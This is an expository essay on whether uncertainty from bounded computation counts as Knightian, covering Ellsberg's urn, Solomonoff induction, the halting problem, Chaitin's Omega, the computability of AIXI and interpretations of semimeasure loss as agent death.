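# Distinguishing Knightian from Bayesian uncertainty under bounded computation

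## Knight's distinction and Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will bring about. The standard Bayesian answer is that the agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be and chooses the option with the highest average value under those probabilities. Uncertainty that an agent handles this way, with a single probability distribution, is Bayesian uncertainty. Many economists and philosophers hold that some uncertainty cannot be handled this way, because nothing determines what the probabilities should be. They call it Knightian uncertainty and usually represent it by a set or an interval of probabilities.

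Neither notion accounts for the work of calculation. A real agent, whether a person or a machine, has limited time and memory, so it can be unsure of something simply because it has not finished working out what its evidence and assumptions imply. In some cases it could never finish. Is this computational uncertainty separate from ordinary uncertainty about the world, and is it what economists mean by Knightian uncertainty? The question involves an old argument in economics about chances that nobody can measure and a computer science theory of an ideal predictor that no computer can run.

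### Knight's risk and Ellsberg's urn

Knightian uncertainty is named after Frank Knight, an American economist who wanted to explain why businesses earn profits when perfect competition should push prices down to costs. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for measurable uncertainty and "uncertainty" for the rest. Risk does not stop competition from eliminating profit, because a firm that knows how often warehouses burn down can insure its own and treat the fires as a fixed cost. Knight argued that profit comes from uncertainty, which nobody can price in advance.

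Knight judged whether a chance is measurable by where the number comes from. The chance of throwing a six follows from the symmetry of the die. The chance that a building will burn this year comes from records of many similar buildings. A manufacturer who is thinking of enlarging a factory can only form an estimate, because the decision involves no such symmetry and is so nearly unique that there is no class of similar cases to count.

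According to Knight, people in the manufacturer's position still act on a probability. They form an estimate, judge how far to trust it, and then act on the result as they would on any other odds. In a single decision, Knight wrote, there is "no difference for conduct" between the measurable and the unmeasurable. He also wrote that anyone who had to bet on an urn of red and black balls in unknown numbers would have to treat the two colours as equally likely. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, a survey of the economic literature, conclude that Knight was distinguishing chances that have an objective basis from chances that don't. They credit the first formal account of beliefs without numerical probabilities to John Maynard Keynes, who published in the same year as Knight. So the modern phrase "Knightian uncertainty", which means that no single probability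 represents what the agent believes, makes a stronger claim than Knight did.

That stronger claim is appealing mainly because of a thought experiment in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). The paper challenges the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, which imply that a consistent chooser acts as if maximizing expected utility under one probability distribution. In the experiment, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion, so there may be anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls. A player chooses between betting on red and betting on black, and then, for the same urn, between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow".

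| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People typically bet on red rather than black, and on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". Machina and Siniscalchi report that experiments have confirmed this pattern. In both cases, people choose the bet whose chance of winning they know.

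No probabilities fit both choices. Write r, b and y for the player's probabilities of red, black and yellow. With only two prizes, a player who prefers $100 to nothing should take whichever bet is likelier to win. Preferring red to black then means r > b. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means b + y > r + y, so b > r. The contradiction holds however much the player dislikes risk and whatever the player guesses about the yellow balls. Ellsberg thought such players were deliberately following a simple rule. They act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat likelier than in their best estimates, without expecting the worst.

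A common way to model these players is to replace the single distribution with a credal set, which Cuzzolin (2021), in *Uncertainty measures*, defines as a closed convex set of probability distributions. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members, and a closed set contains its own boundary. For Ellsberg's urn, the credal set holds every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3 and black anything from 0 to 2/3. The lower expectation of a bet is its smallest expected payoff across the distributions in the set. Under the maxmin rule (called MMEU in forum posts, for "maximize minimum expected utility"), the agent chooses the act with the highest lower expectation.

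If dollars measure value, the lower expectations are about $33 for red and $0 for black in the first choice, and about $33 for "red or yellow" and $67 for "black or yellow" in the second, so the maxmin rule reproduces both of the usual choices. It is harsher than the rule Ellsberg described because it gives the worst case all the weight instead of a little extra. Later sections discuss whether a rational agent should follow the maxmin rule, which is a separate question from whether it describes people.

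Cuzzolin illustrates Knightian uncertainty with a gambler who faces ten doors, each leading to a roulette wheel with a different distribution of outcomes, and does not know which wheel is in play. If the gambler thought the doors equally likely, they could average the ten wheels into a single distribution and bet on that, so the uncertainty would be Bayesian. The extra layer of doubt makes the uncertainty Knightian only if the gambler has no probabilities to assign to the doors.

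A committed Bayesian will reply that probabilities can always be assigned. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, an essay on physics and free will, Aaronson (2013) describes critics who consider "Knightian uncertainty" only a name for a probability analysis that someone gave up too early. He answers that Bayes' rule tells an agent how to revise its starting probabilities, its prior, but not which prior to start from. Two rational people may never agree on one. The most ambitious response is to specify the correct prior, and the usual candidate gives each possible universe a probability proportional to 2^(−n), where n is the length in bits of a computer program that describes it. Aaronson doubts that this candidate can settle the choice of prior. If it could, and if an agent could calculate with it, one distribution would cover every question and no Knightian uncertainty would remain.

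### Solomonoff's mixture

The candidate goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 set out a general method for predicting from data. The method's single task is to predict the next bit in a sequence of zeros and ones from the bits before it. But Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that any problem of inductive inference can be put in this form, whether it concerns the colour of the next raven or tomorrow's stock prices.

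Solomonoff's hypotheses are programs for a fixed universal machine, which can run any program. Each hypothesis prints bits one after another, never takes one back, and is a guess about where the data come from. Random sources need no special treatment, because a biased coin corresponds to a family of programs that share the instructions for simulating the coin and differ in the arbitrary bits that stand in for the tosses.

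Every program gets a weight of 2^(−length), so one extra bit of length halves it. The number has a simple origin. If someone wrote a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, 2^(−n) is the chance of hitting on any particular program of n bits. The mixture then assigns to a string x the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x.

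(Strictly, the sum counts only the part of each program that the machine must read to print x. Otherwise it would count the same program repeatedly, with different useless bits added to the end.) This weighted average of the predictions of all programs is the Solomonoff mixture.

The agent predicts by conditioning on what it has seen. The probability that a 1 follows the string x is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added. Suppose only three programs exist. One has two bits and prints 1111…, so its weight is 1/4. The others have three bits each, so each has a weight of 1/8, and they print 1010… and 110110…. After a single 1, all three programs match the data, and their total weight is 1/2. The two that print another 1 have a combined weight of 3/8, so the mixture gives a second 1 a probability of 3/4. If a second 1 arrives, the program that prints 1010… is ruled out. The remaining weight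 is 3/8, and the probability of a third 1 is 1/4 divided by 3/8, or 2/3.

Sterkenburg (2026), in the critical chapter *Solomonoff Induction*, states a convergence guarantee for the full mixture M. If some computable probability distribution generates the data, then with probability 1 the mixture's predictions converge to that distribution's probabilities. The proof rests on one inequality. Let μ be the distribution that generates the data and w its weight in the mixture. Since M is a sum with w·μ as one of its terms, M(x) is at least w·μ(x) for every string x, however long.

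The inequality also bounds the mixture's log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability a prediction gave to what happened. A forecast of 1/2 has a loss of one bit, and a confident mistake has a loss of many bits. Summed over a sequence, the mixture's loss exceeds that of an agent who knew μ from the start by at most log(1/w). For a source with a weight of 2^(−500), the excess is at most 500 bits, even if the sequence never ends.

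The guarantee covers only computable sources, and Sterkenburg quotes a statistician's quip that nature, as far as anyone knows, is not subject to the restrictions that bind statisticians. The weights also depend on the choice of universal machine, since a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Many writers see that dependence as the main challenge to the theory.

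### Why nobody can compute it

A worse difficulty is that no program can make these predictions. Sterkenburg adapts the argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, a program can calculate the probabilities the predictor assigns to the next bit at each step, and write down a bit with probability 1/2 or less. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never assigns the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so it does not converge on that sequence. Any predictor that converges on every computable sequence, as Solomonoff's does, is therefore uncomputable.

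The obstacle is that some programs in the mixture print a few bits and then either halt or run forever without printing more. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can leave these programs out. The reason is the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s.

The halting problem is to write a program, H, that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly, after a finite time, whether that program eventually halts on that input. No such H can exist. If it did, one could write a program, C, that takes the text of a program p and uses H to check whether p would halt when given its own text as input. C then runs forever if H reports that p halts, and halts if H reports that p runs forever. When C is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H reports, so H is wrong in either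 case.

A method for identifying the programs that never stop making predictions would also solve the halting problem. Given any program p and its input, we can write a new program that runs p without printing anything and then, if p halts, prints zeros forever. The new program keeps making predictions if and only if p halts.

No procedure can even list only programs that never stop printing and still cover every infinite sequence that a program can print. Sterkenburg shows this with an argument about functions on the whole numbers, which can be restated in terms of bits. Given such a list, one could write a program whose nth bit is the opposite of the nth program's nth bit, for every n. This program would never stop printing, yet its output would differ from that of every program on the list, so the list would be incomplete. The argument fails for a list of all programs, because the nth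 program may never print an nth bit to reverse. The mixture therefore has to include every program.

### Missing probability

When some programs stop printing, the probabilities of the possible next bits can add up to less than 1. For example, we can add a fourth program to the three above, with three bits and a weight of 1/8, which prints 11 and then nothing more. After the data 11, the total weight is 1/2. The program that prints a 1 next has a weight of 1/4, and the program that prints a 0 next has a weight of 1/8. The probabilities of 1 and 0 are therefore 1/2 and 1/4, which add up to 3/4. The remaining 1/4 is the silent program's share of the total weight.

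An assignment of this leaky sort is a semimeasure. For an ordinary probability distribution, the probability of a string x equals the sum of the probabilities of its two continuations, x0 and x1. For a semimeasure ν, it may be greater:

ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1).

The difference between the two sides is the missing probability at x, which Wyeth and Hutter and other authors call semimeasure loss. Their simplest example gives the empty string a probability of 1 and every string of n bits, for n of at least 1, a probability of 2^(−n−1), which is half what a fair coin would give. The strings 0 and 1 have probability 1/4 each, so half of the probability is lost before the first bit, and none is lost after that. The Solomonoff mixture loses probability at every string, because for every string some program prints exactly that string and then prints nothing more.

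Nobody can compute M(x), but a program can approximate it from below. It runs all programs in parallel, giving each a few steps at a time and adding new ones as it goes. Whenever one of them has printed x, it adds that program's weight to a running total. The total never falls, and its limit is M(x). Mathematicians call such a quantity lower semicomputable. At no stage does anyone know how far the total is from its limit, because a short program with a large weight may have run for a trillion steps without printing its next bit, and it may print that bit at the next step or never.

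A universal predictor must leak some probability if a program is to approximate it from below. Suppose a program could approximate an ordinary distribution this way. The probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to 1, so rising estimates for the other strings of that length would give falling upper bounds for any string x. The upper and lower bounds would converge on x's probability, making the distribution computable, and Putnam's argument shows that no computable distribution predicts well on every computable sequence. Sterkenburg observes that a mixture of only the computable distributions has the same convergence guarantee and no leak, but no program can approximate this mixture, even from below. He regards semimeasures mainly as a formal device for obtaining a universal predictor that a program can approximate, whereas other authors read the leak as a kind of ignorance.

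Approximating M(x) is also of limited use, because an agent needs the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and the estimates of both terms are still rising. The estimated ratio can therefore go up or down, and a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one. An agent that has to act must stop refining its estimate at some point. Sterkenburg notes that if it uses a computable rule to decide when to stop, its predictor is computable and no longer has the guarantee.

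### Uncertainty about a computation

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the result of a fully specified computation or the truth of a mathematical statement. An example is doubt about whether a program that has stopped printing will ever print again. The program's text is known, and no observation of the outside world bears on what it will do.

The textbook example of uncertainty from limited computation is a digit of pi that the agent has not worked out. Machina and Siniscalchi open by listing the millionth digit, a coin flip and a one-off horse race as uncertainties that most economists would agree are different. Ordinary probability theory requires an agent to give every logical truth a probability of 1. The digit follows from the definition of pi, so a perfectly coherent agent would already be certain of it. Someone who gives each of the ten digits a probability of 1/10 while a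 computer works on the answer violates this requirement, though most people would call that sensible.

By Knight's 1921 test, that digit hardly looks Knightian. The digits already computed form a large class of similar cases, in which each of the ten turns up about a tenth of the time, and an insurer could use that frequency. A known amount of computation will also determine the digit. The silent program is harder to classify. An agent that keeps waiting will eventually see another bit if the program is going to print one, but if it isn't, the agent may wait forever without learning that. It is also not obvious which other programs should count as similar cases.

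An agent that tries to predict with Solomonoff's mixture therefore does not know which program produces its data, or what many of those programs will print. The weights of 2^(−length) express its uncertainty about which program is the right one, but not about what a program that has stopped printing will do next. Under a 2014 proposal, the weighted part is the agent's Bayesian uncertainty and the part it cannot compute is its Knightian uncertainty. It is unclear whether these are two separate kinds of uncertainty, or whether a more thorough agent would also put a probability on the unfinished computations. If the computational kind is separate, it remains to be settled whether it is Knightian, either in the 1921 sense, where nobody has a basis for measuring the chance, or in the later sense, where no single probability is adequate.

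## Knightian uncertainty as the part of an expectation that cannot be computed

The 2014 proposal came up in an online discussion of the maxmin rule, where several people asked how an agent can tell which of its uncertainty is Knightian. An outcome's utility, U, is a number that measures how good the outcome is, and E(U) is the weighted average of U over the programs in Solomonoff's mixture. Under the proposal, the weights express the agent's Bayesian uncertainty, and its Knightian uncertainty is whatever it cannot compute about E(U).

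An agent that reasons within a formal theory, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, can usually prove that E(U) lies between a lower bound a and an upper bound b. Except in trivial cases, a and b differ because of the halting problem. The range from a to b is the agent's expectation interval. Like the credal set for Ellsberg's urn, it gives the agent a range of expected values instead of one.

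The two ranges have different origins, though. A player could empty Ellsberg's urn and count the black balls. The agent already has the definitions of the universal machine and the utility function, which together determine E(U), so observing the world would give it no further information about that value.

The proposal was tentative. Its author doubted that a theory of logical uncertainty could assign a single number to a quantity no program can compute, and suggested stopping programs after a fixed running time and assuming the worst about unfinished histories. The author also thought that most real-life ambiguity aversion might still be a bias, since little of it seems to come from uncomputable expectations.

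### An example with four programs

Suppose the mixture contains four programs, A, B, C and D, and utility runs from 0 to 1. A program that halts produces an outcome with some utility, and a program that never halts counts as utility 0. Program A, with a weight of 1/2, has halted with utility 0.6. Program B, with a weight of 1/4, has halted with utility 0.2. Programs C and D, with weights of 1/8 each, are still running.

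The finished programs contribute 1/2 × 0.6 + 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.35. If neither C nor D ever halts, E(U) is 0.35. If both halt with utility 1, they add 1/4, and E(U) is 0.60. So the agent can establish that E(U) lies between 0.35 and 0.60.

| What the agent learns next | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| C halts with utility 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.575 | 0.125 |
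| Or: C never halts (by proof) | 0.35 | 0.475 | 0.125 |

The width of the interval is always the total weight of the programs whose halting status the agent doesn't know. If C halts, the agent will find out by waiting long enough, and the lower bound will then rise and the upper bound fall. If C never halts, waiting won't narrow the interval, and only a proof that C never halts can lower the upper bound.

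Suppose that D never halts either, but that the agent's theory contains no proof of this. The interval stays at 0.35 to 0.475 forever, although E(U) is exactly 0.35. Whether this matters depends on the alternative. If the alternative is a sure 0.5, the proof about C is enough to show that it is better, because the upper bound of 0.475 is below 0.5. A sure 0.4 is also better, but the agent can never prove it.

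One program like D lists the consequences of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the program runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does, because by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

In *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) built an explicit machine whose behaviour cannot be settled in ZFC. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a table of rules, and its size is the number of its internal states. Theirs had 7,910 states, and others, lately with help from ChatGPT, had reduced the record to 230 by October 2026, according to *Logical independence*, a page kept by BBChallenge, an online collaboration that studies the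 behaviour of small programs.

The collaboration also deals with programs like C. BBChallenge's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin, reports proofs that two previously unresolved machines with two states and five symbols never halt. It also describes a new 493-state machine that cannot be proved to halt or not halt even in ZFC with an added axiom about very large infinite sets. An agent that adopts stronger axioms can resolve some programs it couldn't before, but there will be others it still can't resolve with those axioms.

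### Why no theory can close the gap

The example assumed that D's fate was unprovable. Using Omega, a number defined by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, we can prove that every theory leaves a gap and put a minimum on its size.

Suppose a program counts as 1 if it halts and 0 if it doesn't. Then E(U) is the total weight of all the programs that halt:

Ω = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the programs p that halt.

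Ω is the chance that a program written by coin tosses halts. No program may be the beginning of another, so the total weight is at most 1. As with M(x), the agent can approach Ω from below, by adding the weight of each program that halts. Chaitin (2003), in *From Philosophy to Program Size*, remarks that this total grows extremely slowly.

Let F be a theory whose theorems are all true, and let K(F) be the length in bits of the shortest program that lists them. Suppose F contains a proof that Ω lies between two fractions a and b that are less than 2^(−n) apart. An agent could then run all programs in parallel until the weight of those that have halted passes a. It must pass a eventually, because it climbs towards Ω, and Ω is larger than a. (If Ω equalled a fraction, a program could compute it.)

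After that point, no other program of n bits or fewer can halt, because it would add at least 2^(−n) and push the total above b. The agent would then know exactly which programs of up to n bits halt. It could list all their outputs and print the first string not on the list.

That procedure is a program made up of the K(F) bits that list the theorems of F and c bits of fixed instructions, and it can calculate n from its own length. If n were equal to K(F) + c, the procedure would be a program of n bits that prints a string no program of n bits or fewer prints. This is a contradiction, so the provable bounds on Ω are always at least 2^(−(K(F) + c)) apart.

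As Chaitin states the result, a theory of complexity N can determine at most N + c bits of Ω. For the programming language in his course *The Limits of Mathematics*, c is 15,328. The limit depends on the theory's axioms, and no amount of computing time removes it. An agent could adopt the first thousand bits of Ω as a new axiom and get an interval of width 2^(−1000), but the axiom would be about a thousand bits long. Beyond the limit, each halving of the interval requires at least one more bit of axioms.

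So the bounds cannot meet in general, as the 2014 proposal claims, but the uncertainty between them may not be Knightian. Chaitin recommends treating each bit of Ω as 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, and notes that in the long run every block of digits of a given length appears equally often. By Knight's 1921 test, that would make an unknown bit of Ω measurable, like the throw of a die. An agent that knows only the first few bits could treat the rest as coin tosses and use the midpoint of its interval as its estimate.

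However, each bit of Ω depends on the behaviour of a huge number of programs, so knowing that half of the bits are ones doesn't give an agent the odds that a particular program, such as D, will halt. If the agent tried to estimate those odds from the record of similar programs, it would again face Knight's problem of deciding which cases are similar.

### How much of the gap is unprovable

The minimum gap is very small for any theory of interest. A 230-state machine has two rules per state, and each rule takes about ten bits, so writing out all its rules takes about 4,600 bits. If that machine were program D, it would widen the interval by only 2^(−4600), which is too small to affect any practical decision.

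The unprovable gap is larger than any single program's share of it, and smaller unprovable programs may exist. Aaronson (2025) suggests in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that ZFC may fail to settle the behaviour of machines with only seven, eight or nine states. A seven-state machine takes about 70 bits to specify, so its weight would be less than one part in 10^21, which is negligible but still vastly more than 2^(−4600).

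Running time leaves a bigger gap. Some six-state machines halt only after so many steps that writing the number as a tower of exponents, 10^10^10 and so on, would take more than ten million tens. Even so, *TYBR*, BBChallenge's review of 2025, estimates that about 60% of the six-state problem was solved that year. In an early version of *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin ran enough programs to show that Ω was at least 127/128 for the language then in use. This fixed the first seven bits of Ω, while the theorem would allow a theory to determine thousands.

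So most of the width of a real agent's interval probably comes from programs that the agent could resolve with more time and the axioms it already has. This is a problem for the proposal, which relies on the halting problem to explain why the bounds stay apart. Uncertainty about the millionth digit of pi, which also takes only time to find, hardly seemed Knightian. Chaitin similarly distinguishes mathematical progress that takes only hard work in a fixed theory from progress that takes new concepts.

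All these sizes depend on the choice of universal machine. Someone could design a machine on which the search for a contradiction in ZFC is a one-bit program, with a weight of 1/2. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) use the freedom to choose the machine to show that the gap can ruin a decision. AIXI is a theoretical agent that extends Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward under a mixture of all the environments a program can approximate from below.

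In their construction, the agent sees a signal that specifies a program. One action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. The other gives a reward of 1 at every step if the program halts; otherwise the environment ends and gives no more reward. Their machine gives this environment so much weight that the right action is better by at least 1/8 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that always came within 1/9 of the best possible value would therefore choose correctly every time, and its choices would solve the halting problem, which no computable agent can do.

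Few people would choose such a machine on purpose, but a defender of the proposal must specify which machine defines the weights before claiming that the gap is always negligible or always important.

### Conditioning on a long history

Even on an ordinary machine, a gap that is negligible at the start can become large once the agent has seen data. The agent then needs the expectation given its history, which means dividing by the total weight of the programs that match that history, and this total is tiny when the history is long.

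Suppose programs with a combined weight of 2^(−20), about one in a million, have printed the agent's history, and their average utility is 0.3. Another program with the same weight is still running and hasn't printed anything. Before the agent saw any data, this program could change the expectation by at most a millionth. But if it eventually prints the same history, it will make up half of the remaining weight, and the expectation will be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.65, a range of 0.5, depending on the program's utility.

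More generally, if the programs known to match have total weight m and the silent program has weight w, the interval has width w/(m + w). A longer history reduces m but doesn't change w.

Data can also remove sources of doubt, because it rules out any program that has printed something different from the history. The remaining doubt comes from short programs that have printed nothing, or only the beginning of the history. According to Chaitin, the chance that a random program prints a given string is about 2^(−k), where k is the length of the shortest program that prints it. When k is large, no short program can print the string, but the agent needs to prove this and usually cannot.

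The reason is that a program can search the theorems of F for a proof that some string x has probability M(x) below 2^(−n), and then print x. The program's length is K(F) plus a constant. If n is at least that length, the program alone gives x a probability of at least 2^(−n), so the theorem it found is false. A theory with only true theorems therefore contains no such proof for any string when n is this large. Chaitin uses the same idea to show that a theory can prove only finitely many whole numbers to be incompressible, although infinitely many are.

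Take 20,000 bits as a rough figure for K(F) plus the constant, and let the history be a record of 100,000 coin tosses. Its true probability under the mixture is almost certainly close to 2^(−100,000). The agent can't prove that it is below 2^(−20,000). If it bounds the weights of the matching programs and of the possible latecomers separately, the latecomers could outweigh everything else by a factor of 2^80,000, and the expectation interval stretches from almost 0 to almost 1. (A cleverer proof can sometimes do better. If the utility depends only on what has already happened, for instance, every matching program gives the same answer.)

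The proposal now has the opposite problem, because it gives the agent an interval from 0 to 1 after any long and noisy history, and such an interval is useless for making decisions. The agent also has an excellent reason to ignore the programs that might still turn out to match its record. There are fewer than 2^20,001 programs of 20,000 bits or fewer, and 2^100,000 possible records of the tosses, so the chance that fair tosses match the output of one of those programs is less than 2^(−79,999). This doesn't prove that no such program matches the agent's particular record, but anyone would bet on it. The interval is so wide only because the proposal disregards any evidence weaker than a proof.

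### Estimates without error bars

An agent can also use estimates that eventually converge to the right value but come without guaranteed bounds. Leike and Hutter (2015) work out which versions of Solomonoff's mixture allow this in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. They call a quantity limit computable if some program produces a sequence of estimates that converges to it, even if the estimates go up and down and nobody knows how long they take to get close.

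They argue that an ideal of rational prediction or action should at least be limit computable, because an ordinary computer cannot approximate anything beyond that level. The table combines their results with those of the AIXI paper.

| Quantity | What a program can do |
|---|---|
| M(x), the probability of a string | Approach it from below |
| M(x1)/M(x), the probability that 1 comes next | Converge, with estimates that may rise or fall |
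| The same, rescaled so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 1 | Converge, with estimates that may rise or fall |
| The mixture of only those programs that print forever | Not even converge, for some universal machines |
| Expected reward, counting every reward received | Converge, with estimates that may rise or fall |
| Expected reward over an endless future, counting only histories that never end | Not even converge, for some universal machines |

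The mixture of programs that print forever fails because neither printing nor silence shows whether a program will print forever. A program may stop after printing a billion bits or start again after a year of silence. The proof in Leike and Hutter uses programs that carry out an endless series of searches and print another 0 whenever one succeeds. Such a program prints forever only if every search succeeds, which no finite observation can establish.

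Expected reward behaves the same way. AIXI's original definition counts only rewards in histories that go on forever. In an example from Leike and Hutter, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the history ends, while the other gives a tiny reward once and then nothing forever. An agent that follows the original definition takes the tiny reward, because the history with the larger one ends. If the definition counts every reward the agent receives, the agent takes the 1. The expected reward also becomes limit computable, because it is then a ratio of two sums that a program can approximate from below, provided that no reward is negative.

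The paper also traces the difficulty to programs that may stop. If the environment is certain to continue forever and the agent discounts future rewards at a computable rate, a program can find a policy arbitrarily close to the best one. It can ignore the distant future, where little reward remains, and calculate the probabilities of everything before that to any accuracy. Finding the exact best action is harder because two actions may have equal values. Their estimates then keep getting closer, but the agent can never rule out a small difference between the values.

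These results challenge the proposal because they give the agent an alternative to the interval. If rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent can act at each moment on its current estimate, a single number, and the estimates will converge to the true expectation. But the agent has no guaranteed bound on the current estimate's error. A defender of the proposal can reply that the interval was meant to express exactly this missing bound. An agent that acts on the estimate alone treats one computed in ten seconds the same as one computed in ten years, unless it can also judge how reliable its estimates are.

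### When the expectation does not exist

The interval also depends on the assumption that utility is bounded. With utilities between 0 and 1, an unfinished program can't raise the expectation by more than its weight. If utility has no upper limit, a single unfinished program makes the upper bound infinite, however small its weight, and the expectation itself may not exist.

de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that a computable utility function has convergent expectations under a prior like Solomonoff's only if it is bounded. The agent in the paper feeds a number into an unknown environment, gets a number back, and has a utility for each possible answer. Its hypotheses include every computable function that agrees with the data so far. The probabilities don't have to be computable, but each must be at least as large as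 some positive number that a program can calculate from the hypothesis.

The proof compares how fast utilities grow with how fast probabilities shrink. With all programs listed in order, let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs returns for the input in question. B grows so fast that it exceeds every computable function f infinitely often. Otherwise, adding a constant to f would give a computable function g that is always above B. But a program can be written to find its own place p in the list and return g(p), so B(p) would have to be at least g(p), which is a contradiction.

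For each j, we can turn the program that returns B(j) into a hypothesis about the environment. This hypothesis agrees with all the data so far, then gives an answer whose utility has absolute value at least B(j). The assumption about the prior prevents its probability from shrinking faster than some computable function. Since B overtakes every computable function, the absolute value of the utility is at least 1 divided by the probability for infinitely many j. Each of these hypotheses adds a term of absolute value 1 or more to the expectation, so the sum cannot converge.

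Collecting more data does not solve this problem. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the theorem to an agent that interacts repeatedly with its environment and assigns utility to the whole sequence of its perceptions. After any finite history that leaves utility unbounded above in a way a program can verify, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. The agent then has no basis for preferring one policy to another.

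Even an agent that could solve the halting problem would have no finite expectation to calculate, so this failure does not come from limited computing power. On the proposal's own terms, the fault lies in the Bayesian part, the weighted average over programs, and this leaves no number for the Knightian interval to surround.

De Blanc considers a bounded utility function perhaps the simplest remedy. The agent could also drop some computable environments from its hypotheses, have a utility function that no program can compute, or care about something other than its own perceptions. Some decision theorists keep unbounded utilities and rank options without giving them numerical expectations. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities of different sizes, to give precise values to many expectations that would ordinarily all be infinite. An agent could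 then distinguish a gamble with an infinite expectation from a one-in-ten chance of the same gamble. But in de Blanc's setting, the largest terms grow faster than any program can calculate, so an agent using hyperreal values would still need a way to compare those values.

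## Reading a predictor's missing probability as ignorance

The 2014 proposal located an agent's Knightian uncertainty in the gap between the bounds it could prove on an expectation. Wyeth and Hutter look for it in the probability missing from Solomonoff's mixture because some of its programs stop printing. The original AIXI agent only adds up rewards, and they wanted to give it any utility function. Many of AIXI's hypotheses predict just the beginning of a history, so Wyeth and Hutter had to decide what utility to assign a history that breaks off partway.

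Their simplest semimeasure loses half of its probability before the first bit and then treats every bit as a fair coin toss. Suppose the agent's payoff is the sequence read as a binary fraction, so that 1000… gives 0.5 and 1111… gives 1. The remaining half of the probability is spread evenly over payoffs from 0 to 1, which average 0.5, so it contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the expected payoff. The contribution of the lost half depends on what it means for a hypothesis to stop.

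The missing probability could mean that the agent dies. It could also be a defect in the predictor, which the agent should repair by rescaling the other probabilities. Or it could mean that the agent has no idea how the sequence continues.

### Stopping as death

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. In each turn, AIXI acts and the environment returns a percept (an observation and a reward). Formally, the agent is a rule that maps each history to an action, so if no percept arrives, the rule has no new history to map, and the agent neither observes nor does anything more.

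For an agent that maximizes expected reward, they prove that this is equivalent to entering a state with a reward of 0 forever. To any environment that may stop, they add a "death percept" that has a reward of 0, appears with exactly the missing probability and then repeats forever. The new environment has no missing probability, and every policy has the same value in both environments because the added percepts carry no reward. If death is also worth 0 in the payoff example, the missing half contributes nothing and the expectation is 0.25.

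Adding the same amount to every reward normally changes no decision, but here it can, because the value of death stays fixed at 0. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst outcome, so an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death. Subtracting enough to make every reward negative makes death the best outcome, and the same agent then takes any action that is certain to kill it.

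An agent that has to learn about its environment can also come to underestimate its risk of dying. Suppose one hypothesis gives the agent a 1/2 chance of dying at every step, and another makes the same predictions without the risk. Each step the agent survives halves the odds of the dangerous hypothesis against the safe one, so after ten steps they have fallen by a factor of 1,024. Only the agent's death could raise them, and the agent cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its immediate risk of death goes to zero as it survives, even if the true risk does not. AIXI may still believe that an action it never takes, such as stepping off a cliff, would kill it.

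The best argument for taking a program's stop literally, as a prediction that the sequence ends, is that some real sequences do end. Campbell's *The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability* borrows an example from the statistician C. S. Wallace, in which a process prints data about each stable isotope of the chemical elements in order of atomic weight and stops after the last one, lead-208. Someone who has seen enough of the data should be able to predict that the list will end, and where. The right hypothesis about this process is therefore a program that prints the list and then stops.

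Campbell therefore wants a predictor to divide its probability among three outcomes: a 0, a 1 and no further output. The plain mixture already does this. Up to a constant factor, it gives every outcome at least as much probability as any computable source does, including sources that can stop. The rescaled mixture has this guarantee only for sources that never stop. Campbell adds that no physical source is sure to run forever, because the universe is heading for heat death.

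The isotopes are a favourable case, though, because the data indicate where the list will end. When a machine has a constant risk of breakdown, its past record doesn't indicate when it will stop. The result on survival implies that after the machine has run for a very long time, a predictor assigns almost no probability to its stopping at the next step, whatever the real chance is.

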